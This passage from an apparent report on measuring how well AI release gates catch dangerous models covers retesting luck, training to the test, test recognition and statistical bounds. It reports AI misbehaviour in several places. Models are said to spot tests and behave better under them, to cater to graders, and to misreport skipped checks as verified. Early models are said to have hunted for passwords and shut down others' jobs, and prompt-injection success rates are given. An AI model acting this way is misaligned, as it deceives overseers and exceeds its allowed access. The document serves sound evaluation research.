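The calculation depends heavily on repeated attempts being independent. If a gate misses dangerous models only because none of its tests covers their kind of danger, those models pass on the first attempt, and dangerous models that the tests do cover fail every time. Retesting then lets no more dangerous models through, and the share stays at 4.3%. Real gates presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, putting the share between 4.3% and 15%.

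### Luck in a passing score

Most gate tests produce a score that depends partly on luck, including which questions came up, which of its possible answers the model happened to give, and how the grader read them. A gate that releases the highest-scoring models therefore tends to select for luck as well as ability. The luck doesn't carry over into use, so released models tend to do worse in the field than they did at the gate. This effect, called regression to the mean, can occur even if nobody cheats and the model doesn't change.

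Suppose candidates comply with 10% of forbidden requests on average, and that 60% of the variation in their scores reflects real differences while the rest is chance. The best guess for a model's true rate is then

10% + 0.6 × (score − 10%).

A released model that scored 2% has an expected true rate of 5.2%, and a withheld model that scored 20% has an expected true rate of 16%. Their scores are 18 points apart, but their expected true rates are only 10.8 points apart. An analyst who treats gate scores as true rates will therefore underestimate the risk of released models and overestimate the risk of withheld ones.

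Repeated attempts make this worse if the developer reports only the best one. When chance moves a score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five attempts makes the model look 2.3 points better than it is, on average. The developer can easily fix this by running the test once more on fresh questions after the decision and recording that score, which had no influence on whether the model passed.

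### Training until the model passes

A developer can also train a model until it passes, rather than retest it unchanged and give it more chances to pass by luck. The training may really improve the model, or it may teach the model to do well on the test and little else.

Suppose the developer trains the 270 dangerous models that the example gate stopped at the first attempt until they all pass, and also lets through the 35 safe models that the gate stopped by mistake. If the training actually makes 80% of the 270 safe, the developer releases 84 dangerous models out of 1,000, or 8.4%. If it makes only 20% of them safe, the developer releases 246, or 24.6%. The gate scores can be identical in both cases.

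Rerunning the same test would expose a lucky pass, but a model trained to the test would pass again, so detecting that takes a different test or field data. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss both problems as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They warn that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. A field record worse than the gate scores could come from luck, from training, or from a model that behaves differently under test, and each explanation needs its own evidence.

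Anthropic points out that repeatedly adjusting a model's training and checking the result against the same evaluation can have a similar effect to training on the evaluation itself. For Mythos Preview, it therefore kept three sets of material apart. When staff found a problem through an audit or by monitoring real use, they built a simple test that recreated it and tried out remedies against that test. They took the training data for the remedies from a third source, and they kept the audits and monitoring out of this cycle of adjusting and checking.

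The company judges the risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment tests to be low. That seems reasonable for training directly on the tests, but the tests become less separate from training as they are used, because each problem the audits find shapes the next round of training. A technical error also gave the scoring software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. The company had meant to leave that reasoning unscored, and it does not know how much the error changed the way the model reasons.

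Training can also make a model cater to graders in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released that June, reports internal signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work. When researchers suppressed those signs in coding exercises whose graders were easy to exploit, the model claimed less often that it had followed its instructions, and its scores for behaviour fell. The suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work rather than the code, and the signs were much weaker in real coding sessions. This is a mild case, but the model had been scoring higher for something that users do not need.

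### Models that recognise tests

A gate score predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in the test, and recent models can often tell the two apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports findings from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In the main set of behavioural tests, researchers found signs that the model privately suspected a test in 7.6% of turns, with another 9.4% unclear. In real coding sessions by the company's staff, they found such signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, which makes suspicion roughly 30 times as common in the tests. The signs appeared in about 29% of test transcripts, but that figure isn't comparable with the per-turn rates because a transcript contains many turns.

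The effect of this on a score depends on how differently the model acts when it is suspicious. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it suspects 29% of the tests, its measured rate is 3.8%, not far below the true 5%. If it suspects 90% of them, the measured rate is 1.4%.

Suppose a second model misbehaves in 8% of real situations and 1% of suspected tests, and suspects 90% of the tests, so that it scores 1.7%. A gate that compared the two scores would stop the safer model, which scored 3.8%, and release the more dangerous one. Test recognition is therefore most damaging to a gate when some candidates are better at it than others.

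Suspicion also varies by scenario. For Mythos Preview, it was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and in high-stakes scenarios that gave the model great freedom. A gate relies on these scenarios for evidence about severe harm. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, which is mildly reassuring.

A more direct check is to weaken the internal activity associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, behaviour got moderately worse, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it still misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Its results on tests of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic tried three ways of weakening this activity in Mythos 5, and only one clearly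 reduced the model's talk of being tested while increasing misbehaviour. Suppressing unrelated concepts, such as whether a train was arriving or leaving, sometimes had a comparable effect on misbehaviour. The experiments suggest that suspicion makes scores look somewhat better than they should, but the methods are too crude to show how much to correct them.

More realistic tests help only partly. Test scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion in Mythos 5, but on two of the three measures still clearly more than the real sessions did. Some scenarios may be impossible to disguise, because a request to buy weapons-grade uranium would look odd anywhere. Anthropic cannot tell whether a real event of that kind would arouse the same suspicion, since it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes. (OpenAI has measured how often models recognise simulations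 built from recorded conversations as tests.)

### A model stopped for one hazard

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The main reason was that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. On a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations that maintain important software access for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

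The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, so an analyst who used the published policy to infer what the gate selects on would have missed the reason for the company's most prominent refusal to release a model.

Anthropic rated the model the best-aligned it had trained by essentially every available measure. Attempts to misuse it in adversarial tests succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released to anyone. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A more skilled model can do more damage when it errs, and people give it harder tasks and watch it less. If a model takes half as many reckless actions as its predecessor but each does three times the damage, the total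 damage is 1.5 times as great.

Whether this withheld model was riskier than the released ones therefore depends on the harm. Monotonicity, the assumption that withheld models are on average at least as risky as released ones, is plausible here for help with hacking. But the test scores suggest that the withheld model took misaligned actions less often than the released ones. Anthropic also rated the next-generation Mythos 5, a version of which it sells to the public, slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment.

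The contrast is sharper for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. When the two models used a web browser without extra safeguards, professional attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, the model on sale, and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, the withheld one. With a new set of safeguards, they failed every time against both. An analyst who assumed that the withheld model was at least as easy to hijack as the one on sale would have been wrong by a factor of five. These test results have the weaknesses described above, but they are enough to rule out treating risk as a single quantity. The analyst has to defend monotonicity separately for each harm before using it to set bounds.

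Mythos Preview had already been through another gate. In February, before letting staff use an early version as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that the assessments had not revealed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in monitored internal use. For example, early versions searched computer memory for passwords that staff had not given them. One, asked to stop a single evaluation job, took down everyone's similar jobs as well. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

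The reasons for the miss would apply to many gates. The automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. The short deadline also focused attention on the most blatant failures.

### The same class of model, released with safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Without safeguards, it was if anything modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but the safeguards had changed since April. Anthropic had built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass most questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They step in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, only to the Glasswing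 partners.

The same weights thus passed the gate for public release in one configuration and were withheld in another. As with Astra, the field record is very little evidence of what the public would do with the model's hacking skills without the safeguards.

Amazon researchers soon found a way round some of the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic found in its own tests that much weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1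 July. An analyst should treat the three days in June and the period from July as two different releases, because the safeguards differ.

### Checks an outsider can run

Outsiders can't measure a gate's accuracy directly, but they can look for signs of it. The most informative check is to compare released models' gate scores with their later incident rates per hour of use, adjusted for under-reporting. If the models that barely passed have higher rates than those that passed easily, the scores carry information about risk.

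A weak relationship is harder to interpret, because the models with the worst scores are missing from the comparison. Suppose scores and incident rates would have a correlation of 0.7 if the developer released all 20 candidates in the invented year. Among the 14 with the best scores, the expected correlation falls to about 0.57 (assuming that both quantities roughly follow a bell curve). A measured correlation of 0.57 in 14 models would have a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.85. Safeguards make the relationship even harder to interpret, because developers put the strongest ones on the most capable models. The comparison should therefore use scores from tests with the safeguards on.

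Nobody has published such a comparison for a series of frontier models, and the informal reports conflict. Anthropic finds that its models have behaved in use broadly as its tests led it to expect. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* recounts that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned on difficult research tasks than their system cards had led him to expect. For instance, the models skipped checks and reported the results as verified. Greenblatt acknowledges that his tasks were harder and stranger than most. Both reports could be right if the gate scores predict behaviour well in routine use but badly on difficult work.

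An outsider should also ask how many attempts each model needed, whether the developer changed it between attempts, and what it scored each time. In the retesting example, knowing the number of attempts was enough to change the chance that a released model was dangerous from 4% to 94%. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that safety evaluations fix the number of attempts in advance and report results for that number. They are writing about attackers' attempts on a model, where the number clearly matters. In one set of prompt-injection tests, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 4.8% with a hundred. The same rule would suit a developer's attempts to get a model through its own gate.

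Recorded reasons for refusing to release models show which harms the gate selects on. If a developer's files list five refusals for hacking ability and one for cost, its released models are probably safer than its unreleased ones on hacking, but possibly no different on bad medical advice. The reasons must have been recorded at the time of the decision, and the record must include decisions that the written policy did not require. Outsiders don't have this information for most refusals. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

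## Bounding the risk of withheld models

An analyst who knows nothing about a gate's accuracy can still work out the lowest and highest rates of harm that the record allows. Econometricians call these two values bounds. They call the general approach partial identification, because data and assumptions together narrow a quantity to a range without fixing it at one number. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the usual order of work. The analyst starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. A reader who rejects the second assumption can stop at the first and still have a usable result. (Sensitivity analysis, a related practice, goes the other way. It starts with a model strong enough to give a single number and then relaxes the most doubtful assumptions.)

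### The range from the data alone

By the law of total probability, the rate in a whole group is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by their size. Let *Y* = 1 if a candidate would cause a serious incident in standard use, and *R* = 1 if the developer released it. Then

P(*Y* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 1) × P(*R* = 1) + P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 0) × P(*R* = 0),

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the invented year of 20 candidates, the developer knows three of the four terms on the right: 2/14, 14/20 and 6/20. The remaining one, P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 0), is the unknown rate *w* among the six withheld models, so the equation is the familiar

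rate for all 20 = 0.10 + 0.30 × *w*.

Since *w* is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, which gives worst-case bounds on the overall rate. If none of the six withheld models would cause a serious incident, the rate is 10%, or 2 dangerous models out of 20. If all six would, it is 40%, or 8 out of 20.

The range is 30 percentage points wide because the developer withheld 30% of the candidates. Moving *w* from 0 to 1 adds that whole share to the total, whatever the incident rate among released models. Better field data can therefore shift both ends of the range together but cannot bring them closer. A stricter gate leaves more uncertainty about the full set of candidates. Stopping 2 of the 20 would leave a range of 10 points, and stopping 12 would leave 60.

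*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran tried this idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski revived it for causal questions in 1990.

The range of 10% to 40% looks informative mainly because 14 of the 20 outcomes are on record. For the six withheld models alone, *w* could be anywhere from 0 to 100% based on the field data.

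The calculation also requires the number of withheld models. If an outside researcher knows only that the developer withheld between 0 and 20 models, there could be up to 34 candidates, and the range runs from 2/34, or 5.9%, to 22/34, or 64.7%. If a register showed that the developer withheld six, the width of the range would fall from 59 percentage points to 30.

### Adding monotonicity

Monotonicity, written formally, is the assumption that

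P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 0) ≥ P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 1).

In the example, this means that *w* is at least 14.3%, the rate among released models. The lower bound for all 20 candidates rises to 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.143, which is also 14.3%. The upper bound stays at 40%. (Here *w* is an average probability over the six models, so it need not correspond to a whole number of them.)

Under this assumption, the figure that a careless analyst would have reported as the rate for all candidates is the lowest possible rate. This is useful because it shows that any error in that figure is an underestimate. But the assumption removes 4.3 points from the 30-point range, all from the low end, so it doesn't reduce the highest possible rate, which is what a regulator mostly wants to know.

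Monotonicity is a claim about averages, so some of the six models can be harmless. It would hold even if the developer had dropped two of them because of running costs, provided the other four were risky enough to compensate. The lower bound goes back to 10% where monotonicity fails, as it did for prompt injection with Mythos Preview.

### Why the same assumption helped more with infections

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used a similar assumption early in the pandemic, with a much better result. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population and New York about 1.7%. With nothing known about the untested, the range for the infection rate in Illinois was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. But health officials were mostly testing people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that the untested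 were no more likely to be infected than the tested.

In Illinois, 19.5% of the people tested had a positive result. Manski and Molinari treated every positive result as correct and assumed that between 10% and 40% of the negative results were wrong. The highest possible infection rate among the tested was therefore

0.195 + 0.40 × 0.805 = 0.517.

By assumption, the untested could not exceed that rate either, so it became the upper bound for the whole state. The range for Illinois was 0.001 to 0.517. The same steps gave 0.008 to 0.645 for New York, where 40.8% of tests were positive.

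| | Infections in Illinois | Invented release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with no outcome | 99.5% | 30% |
| Group with recorded outcomes | Probably riskier | Probably safer |
| Range from the data alone | 0.1% to nearly 100% | 10% to 40% |
| Range with monotonicity | 0.1% to 51.7% | 14.3% to 40% |

The assumption halved the range for Illinois but barely changed it for the release gate, even though Illinois was missing far more of its data, because selection ran in the opposite direction. Health officials first tested the people most likely to be infected, so the recorded rate was an upper bound on the rate among everyone else. Because developers release the models least likely to cause harm, the recorded rate of harm is only a lower bound for withheld models, which could be far worse without contradicting the field data.

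A regulator with the power to order tests could instead cap the estimate by testing the most alarming withheld models first. Suppose tests could establish that exactly one of the three most worrying models among the six would cause a serious incident. If the other three are on average no riskier, at most one of them would too. The total would then be at most 4 out of 20, or 20%. Testing the three least worrying models first would not set such a cap for the others.

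### Limiting how much riskier withheld models can be

To lower the upper bound without new tests, an analyst has to assume a limit on how much riskier the withheld models are than the released ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a general way to do this for selective labels. It bounds the difference in risk between unselected and selected cases with the same recorded features. The useful assumptions lie between fixing this difference at zero, which means that selection hid nothing important, and letting it take any possible value, which brings back the worst-case bounds.

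In one version, the analyst states the limit as a factor, written Γ (the Greek capital gamma). The rate among unselected cases is at most Γ times the rate among selected ones. If withheld models are at most three times as risky as released ones, then *w* is at most 3 × 14.3%, or 42.9%, and the upper bound for all 20 candidates is

0.10 + 0.30 × 0.429 = 22.9%.

Together with monotonicity, this gives a range of 14.3% to 22.9%, a third as wide as the range from monotonicity alone. The next table shows how quickly the upper bound changes with the factor. Its last column gives the share of all dangerous candidates that the gate would have stopped if *w* were at its highest.

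| Largest factor allowed (Γ) | Highest *w* | Upper bound for all 20 | Dangerous candidates stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 18.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 22.9% | 56% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 31.4% | 68% |
| 7 | 100% | 40% | 75% |

Any claim about the factor therefore implies something about how well the gate works. A developer who argues that its withheld models are at most three times as risky as its released ones is conceding that its gate stopped no more than 56% of the dangerous candidates. It can't consistently claim both that its gate is accurate and that its withheld models are not much worse than the released ones, though it would presumably like to. The accurate gate in the earlier example left withheld models about 20 times as likely to be dangerous as released ones, so a factor of three is optimistic for a gate that works well.

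The exact form of the limit also matters. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2021) reanalysed the data from Illinois and New York using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Requiring the odds of being tested to be at least twice as high for infected people as for uninfected people cut his upper bound for Illinois from 27.9% to 16.2%, and requiring them to be at least five times as high cut it to 8.9%. In the invented year, limiting the withheld models to three times the *odds* of a serious incident, rather than three times the *rate*, makes the highest *w* 33.3% and the overall upper bound 20%. An analyst who writes "three times as risky" should specify whether that refers to the rate or the odds.

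### What could justify the factor

Rambachan and colleagues describe several sources for such limits, some of which are little more than convention. For example, researchers studying bail have recalculated their results under different assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would have missed court than released ones. Lenders have scaled up the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate for rejected ones. AI developers can use the same procedure but need their own numbers, since nothing about loans or bail indicates how much riskier a withheld model is than a released one.

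A better source is a proxy outcome, a related result that is on record for every case. A bank that cannot observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid may still know whether the same person defaulted on a credit card. A developer could create a proxy by running a new test on stored copies of all 20 candidates after the release decisions. Suppose the test result matches the field record for 12 of the 14 released models, an error rate of 14.3%, and the test flags two of the six withheld models, or 33.3%, as dangerous. If the error rate is the same for withheld models, *w* can differ from 33.3% by at most 14.3 percentage points. That puts *w* between 19.0% and 47.6%, and the rate for all 20 candidates between 15.7% and 24.3%. The highest *w* is 3.3 times the released rate, so there would now be some evidence for a factor of about three.

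The weak point is the assumption that the test errs equally often in both groups. If the withheld models are better at recognising tests, the test will miss more of the dangerous ones among them. Twelve matches out of 14 is also thin evidence for an error rate.

Limits can also come from cases being assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient decision-makers, as defendants sometimes are to judges, but nobody assigns AI models to gates at random.

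A factor borrowed from another field may also be too small for withheld models. A bank can compare a rejected applicant with accepted applicants who have the same income and credit history. The factor then has to cover only what the bank's records leave out, so a modest value may be reasonable. A capability threshold can violate the assumption, made by Rambachan and colleagues, that every kind of case had some chance of selection. Where it does, the factor for a withheld model has to cover the visible gap in test scores as well as any hidden differences, and it should be correspondingly larger.

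### Finding the factor at which a conclusion fails

If nobody can defend a particular factor, an analyst can calculate the breakdown value, which is how large the factor would have to be to change a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues calculated one using 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Among the funded applications, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes. This gap could vanish across all applicants only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Judging whether that ratio is plausible is easier than choosing a factor from scratch.

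Suppose a regulator has set a safety limit for the invented developer: at most 20% of all candidates may be the kind that would cause a serious incident. The breakdown value solves

0.10 + 0.30 × Γ × 0.143 = 0.20,

which gives Γ = 2.33. At that point *w* is 33.3%, or two of the six withheld models. Anyone who thinks that three of the six could be dangerous has no grounds for saying that the developer meets the limit. A breakdown value of 2.33 is also low compared with the factor of about 20 that an accurate gate could produce, so the conclusion is fragile.

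The answer depends on which rate the limit covers. If the regulator were deciding whether to allow release of the six withheld models, it would care about *w* itself. A limit of 25% on *w* has a breakdown value of 0.25 / 0.143, or 1.75. The regulator should set the limit before anyone does the calculation, since a developer could otherwise pick one that makes its conclusion seem robust.

### Comparing incident rates before and after a gate is tightened

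When a developer tightens its gate, the incident rate among released models may fall for at least two reasons. The stricter gate may have stopped models that the old one would have passed, or the models that would have passed either gate may now cause less harm, perhaps because of better safeguards. Trimming bounds separate these two effects as far as the data allow.

Lee (2008) developed these bounds in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised experiment had compared applicants who could enrol with others who could not. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme had changed who had a job. Comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups would have mixed that change with any effect on wages.

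The method also applies to a release gate. Suppose a developer reviews 100 candidate models under its old gate and releases 80, of which 16 cause a serious incident, a rate of 20%. It then tightens the gate and improves its safeguards at the same time. It releases 76 of the next 100 candidates, of which 6 cause a serious incident, a rate of 7.9%.

Assume that any model able to pass the new gate would also have passed the old one. Then the 80 earlier releases consist of 76 models that either gate would have passed and 4 that only the old gate would have passed. Those four make up a share of

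(0.80 − 0.76) / 0.80 = 5%

of the earlier releases. Nobody knows which four they are, so the analyst removes the four that make the answer lowest, and then the four that make it highest. If all four caused incidents, the other 76 account for 12, a rate of 15.8%. If none did, the other 76 account for all 16, a rate of 21.1%. For models that would pass either gate, the rate therefore fell by between 7.9 and 13.2 points. Stopping more models cannot account for the whole improvement. The better safeguards might explain the rest, but so might a change in users or a lucky year.

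The result is much less useful when the gate changes a lot. If the new gate had released only 60 models, with 6 incidents, the analyst would have to remove 20 of the 80 earlier ones. Those 20 could include all 16 that caused incidents, or none of them. The earlier incident rate for models that both gates would pass could then be anywhere from 0% to 26.7%, compared with 10% afterwards. The analyst could not tell whether such models had become safer or more dangerous.

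Lee's results show how well the method can work in good conditions. At the end of the four-year follow-up, the worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages were about −75% and 80%. With trimming, and after allowing for sampling error, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. At week 90 the estimated range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, although 54% of wages were missing. The range was so narrow because almost the same share of people were in work in both groups, so there was almost nothing to trim.

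Two assumptions made this possible. The groups had to be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensured. A developer's successive batches of candidates have no such guarantee, and later models are usually more capable. The programme also could not push some people into work and others out of it. Lee calls this assumption monotonicity, but it differs from the monotonicity used above, so "one-way tightening" is a clearer name for the version about gates. Lee describes the assumption as fundamentally untestable with data on outcomes, treatment and selection alone. A company would violate one-way tightening if it added a hacking test while relaxing a rule about biology, because some models would pass only the new gate.

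Even a small violation of the one-way assumption can make the trimming bounds exclude the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 but the true effect is zero, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that there was an effect.

Without one-way tightening, the conclusion of the gate example no longer follows. The old gate stops 20 candidates in 100 and the new one stops 24, so the analyst knows only that at least 56 would pass both. The rate for models that would pass both could have fallen by as much as 28.6 points or risen by as much as 10.7. Lee attributes the reasoning behind these bounds to Zhang and Rubin.

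*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) offers a partial remedy by applying the assumption within groups of cases that share background characteristics, where it may be more believable. This can also narrow the bounds. The paper's reanalysis of an experiment on conversations between supporters of opposing parties suggested that the assumption might not hold for the participants as a whole. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) also uses background characteristics in this way. But splitting a few dozen AI models into such groups would leave most groups nearly empty.

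### Adding sampling error

The bounds on the invented year treat 14.3% as the exact rate for released models. This is right if the analyst asks only what would have happened had the developer released these particular 20 candidates. In that case, 2 incidents in 14 models is a complete count, and the bounds of 10% to 40% need no adjustment. Manski and Molinari took this view of their data. They treated the states and Italy as the populations of interest, rather than as samples from something larger, and gave no measure of statistical precision.

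A developer who wants to know how its gate performs in general, or what to expect from next year's candidates, has to treat the 14 models as a sample. The 95% confidence interval given earlier (1.8% to 42.8%) then applies. The analyst recalculates the lower bound using the bottom of this interval and the upper bound using the top.

| Assumptions | Treating 14.3% as exact | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
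| None | 10% to 40% | 1.2% to 60% |
| Monotonicity | 14.3% to 40% | 1.8% to 60% |
| Monotonicity and a factor of at most 3 | 14.3% to 22.9% | 1.8% to 60% |

The range has to widen because sampling error makes its two ends uncertain. In *What's the Harm?*, a paper on how many people a change harms, Kallus (2022) likewise builds confidence intervals that add sampling error to the uncertainty already in the bounds.

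In the last row of the table, the true rate among released models is assumed to be 42.8%, the top of the confidence interval. Three times that is more than 100%, so the factor of three no longer limits the rate among withheld models. The 20% safety limit also has no breakdown value, because the released models alone would contribute 0.70 × 42.8%, or 30%, to the overall rate. The developer would exceed the limit even if all six withheld models were harmless.

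When the range is wide, the true rate cannot be near both ends at once, and Stoye notes that the correct interval is then practically a one-sided limit at each end. For the worst-case bounds, this gives an interval of about 2% to 57% instead of 1% to 60%.

Stoye could ignore sampling error because the states had tested so many people that it was tiny compared with the width of the bounds. For a release gate with 2,000 candidates and the same rates, the worst-case range including sampling error would be 8.8% to 41.3%, and nearly all of that width would come from the gate. With 20 candidates, sampling error and the gate are both serious problems. Under-reporting would widen the range further.

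### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

Cochran's complaint applies here too, since a regulator who hears that the rate is "between 10% and 40%" may fairly ask what to do with that range. Lee made a similar point about the worst-case bounds for the Job Corps, which were almost as consistent with a very harmful programme as with a very helpful one. The objection is even stronger for the withheld models themselves, because without assumptions their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

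Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that the width accurately reflects what the data can support. A narrower range requires stronger assumptions, and if nobody can defend them, the extra precision is false. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and blames incentives, since scientists gain by producing strong findings and the public wants simple answers. He also warns against "wishful extrapolation", which relies on untenable assumptions, and "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions based on different assumptions. Both could easily happen here. A developer could apply the released rate to every candidate and announce 14.3%, while a critic could assume that the gate stopped only dangerous models and announce 40%. Nobody could refute either figure using the field data. Reporting the whole range at least makes it clear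 that they disagree about six models.

Manski and Molinari followed this advice. Their ranges for the infection rate were roughly 50 percentage points wide or more, and they declined to report narrower ones because they saw no credible basis for further assumptions. They invited readers who could justify stronger assumptions to add them. Even these wide ranges were informative. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April, but the bounds put the death rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%. In the invented year, the worst-case bounds similarly imply that at least one candidate in ten was dangerous, but no more than half were.

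Stoye agreed with Manski and Molinari's general approach but showed that a wide range can still rest on a poor assumption. They allowed up to 40% of negative results to be wrong, so their upper bound could never fall below 40%, even if every test in a state came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, a rate that medical researchers had studied directly. His ranges were 0.1% to 27.9% for Illinois and 0.7% to 58.3% for New York. He argues that his assumptions are, if anything, more credible, and that his results would have cast strong doubt at the time on the idea that Covid was no deadlier than flu.

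This qualifies Manski's reply but does not refute it. An analyst should not accept a wide range merely because it looks cautious, and should look for assumptions about quantities that somebody has measured. For a release gate, it is better to make an assumption about the share of dangerous models it stops than about the factor Γ, because a developer can estimate that share by planting faulty models. If the hypothetical gate stopped at most 60% of dangerous candidates, then at most three of the six withheld models would be dangerous, and the upper bound for all 20 would be 25%. The evidence so far does not support such a cap. The catch rate in Anthropic's audits was 79%, and a cap of 75% or more would allow all six withheld models to be dangerous.

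Manski and Molinari preferred better data to stronger assumptions as a way to narrow their ranges, and they called for random testing of the population. In the invented year, each withheld model whose outcome became known would narrow the worst-case range by 5 points.

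## Correcting for selection with a statistical model

An analyst who finds the bounds too wide can get a single estimate by assuming more about how the gate works. The usual tool is a selection model, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s to handle missing wage data for people without jobs. It has one equation for the release decision and another for risk. If the analyst can estimate how closely the two are linked, they can use the record of the released models to predict the risk of the withheld ones. But the field data contain very little information about that link.

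### The release equation and the risk equation

For each candidate, let *c* be the developer's level of concern about it at the gate. Let *y* be the base-10 logarithm of its incident rate in standard use, so that a rise of 1 in *y* means ten times as many incidents per hour. The model is

*c* = γ′*z* + *u*

*y* = β′*x* + ε,

and the developer releases the candidate if *c* is zero or less. Here *z* and *x* are features on record, such as test scores and intended use, and γ′*z* and β′*x* are weighted sums of those features. The error term *u* covers everything else that influenced the decision, such as the misgivings of staff who had tried the model. The error term ε covers everything else that influences the risk. The standard deviation of *u* is 1, which only fixes the unit of concern, and that of ε is σ. The correlation between the two is ρ.

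If the staff's misgivings are well founded, models with a high *u* also tend to have a high ε, and ρ is positive. Released models are then safer than their recorded features suggest, and withheld models more dangerous. If ρ is zero, released and withheld models with the same features are equally risky on average. (Most textbooks write the release equation for the tendency to be observed, not for the tendency to be withheld, which reverses the sign of ρ. The signs below all follow the version given here.)

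The size of ρ depends on whether the analyst has the gate's test scores. A developer's own analyst can include them in *z* and *x*, but an outsider who lacks the scores has to leave them in the error terms, which makes the correlation higher for the same gate.

Because *y* is a logarithm, under-reporting lowers it by the same amount for every model if the same share of incidents is reported for each, so the comparison between withheld and released models isn't affected. But zero has no logarithm, so an analyst with many released models that have no recorded incidents needs the bivariate probit, a version for yes-or-no outcomes that works on the same principle.

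### Deriving the correction

Heckman's model assumes that *u* and ε jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. It follows that ε splits into a part proportional to *u* and a remainder *v* that has nothing to do with *u*:

ε = ρσ*u* + *v*.

To find the average ε among released models, the analyst therefore needs only their average *u*. The developer releases a candidate when *u* is no higher than *t* = −γ′*z*. Write φ(*t*) for the height of the bell curve at *t* and Φ(*t*) for the share of the curve below *t*, which is also the candidate's chance of release. The slope of the curve at any point *u* is −*u*φ(*u*), so the integral of *u*φ(*u*) over all values up to *t* is −φ(*t*). Dividing by the share released gives an average *u* of −φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*) for released models. The same steps give φ(*t*)/(1 − Φ(*t*)) for withheld ones. Hence

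average *y* if released = β′*x* − ρσ × φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*)

average *y* if withheld = β′*x* + ρσ × φ(*t*)/(1 − Φ(*t*)).

Econometricians call φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*) the inverse Mills ratio. The table gives the corrections for several chances of release.

| Chance of release | Correction if released | Correction if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.11 × ρσ | +2.06 × ρσ |
| 70% | −0.50 × ρσ | +1.16 × ρσ |
| 50% | −0.80 × ρσ | +0.80 × ρσ |
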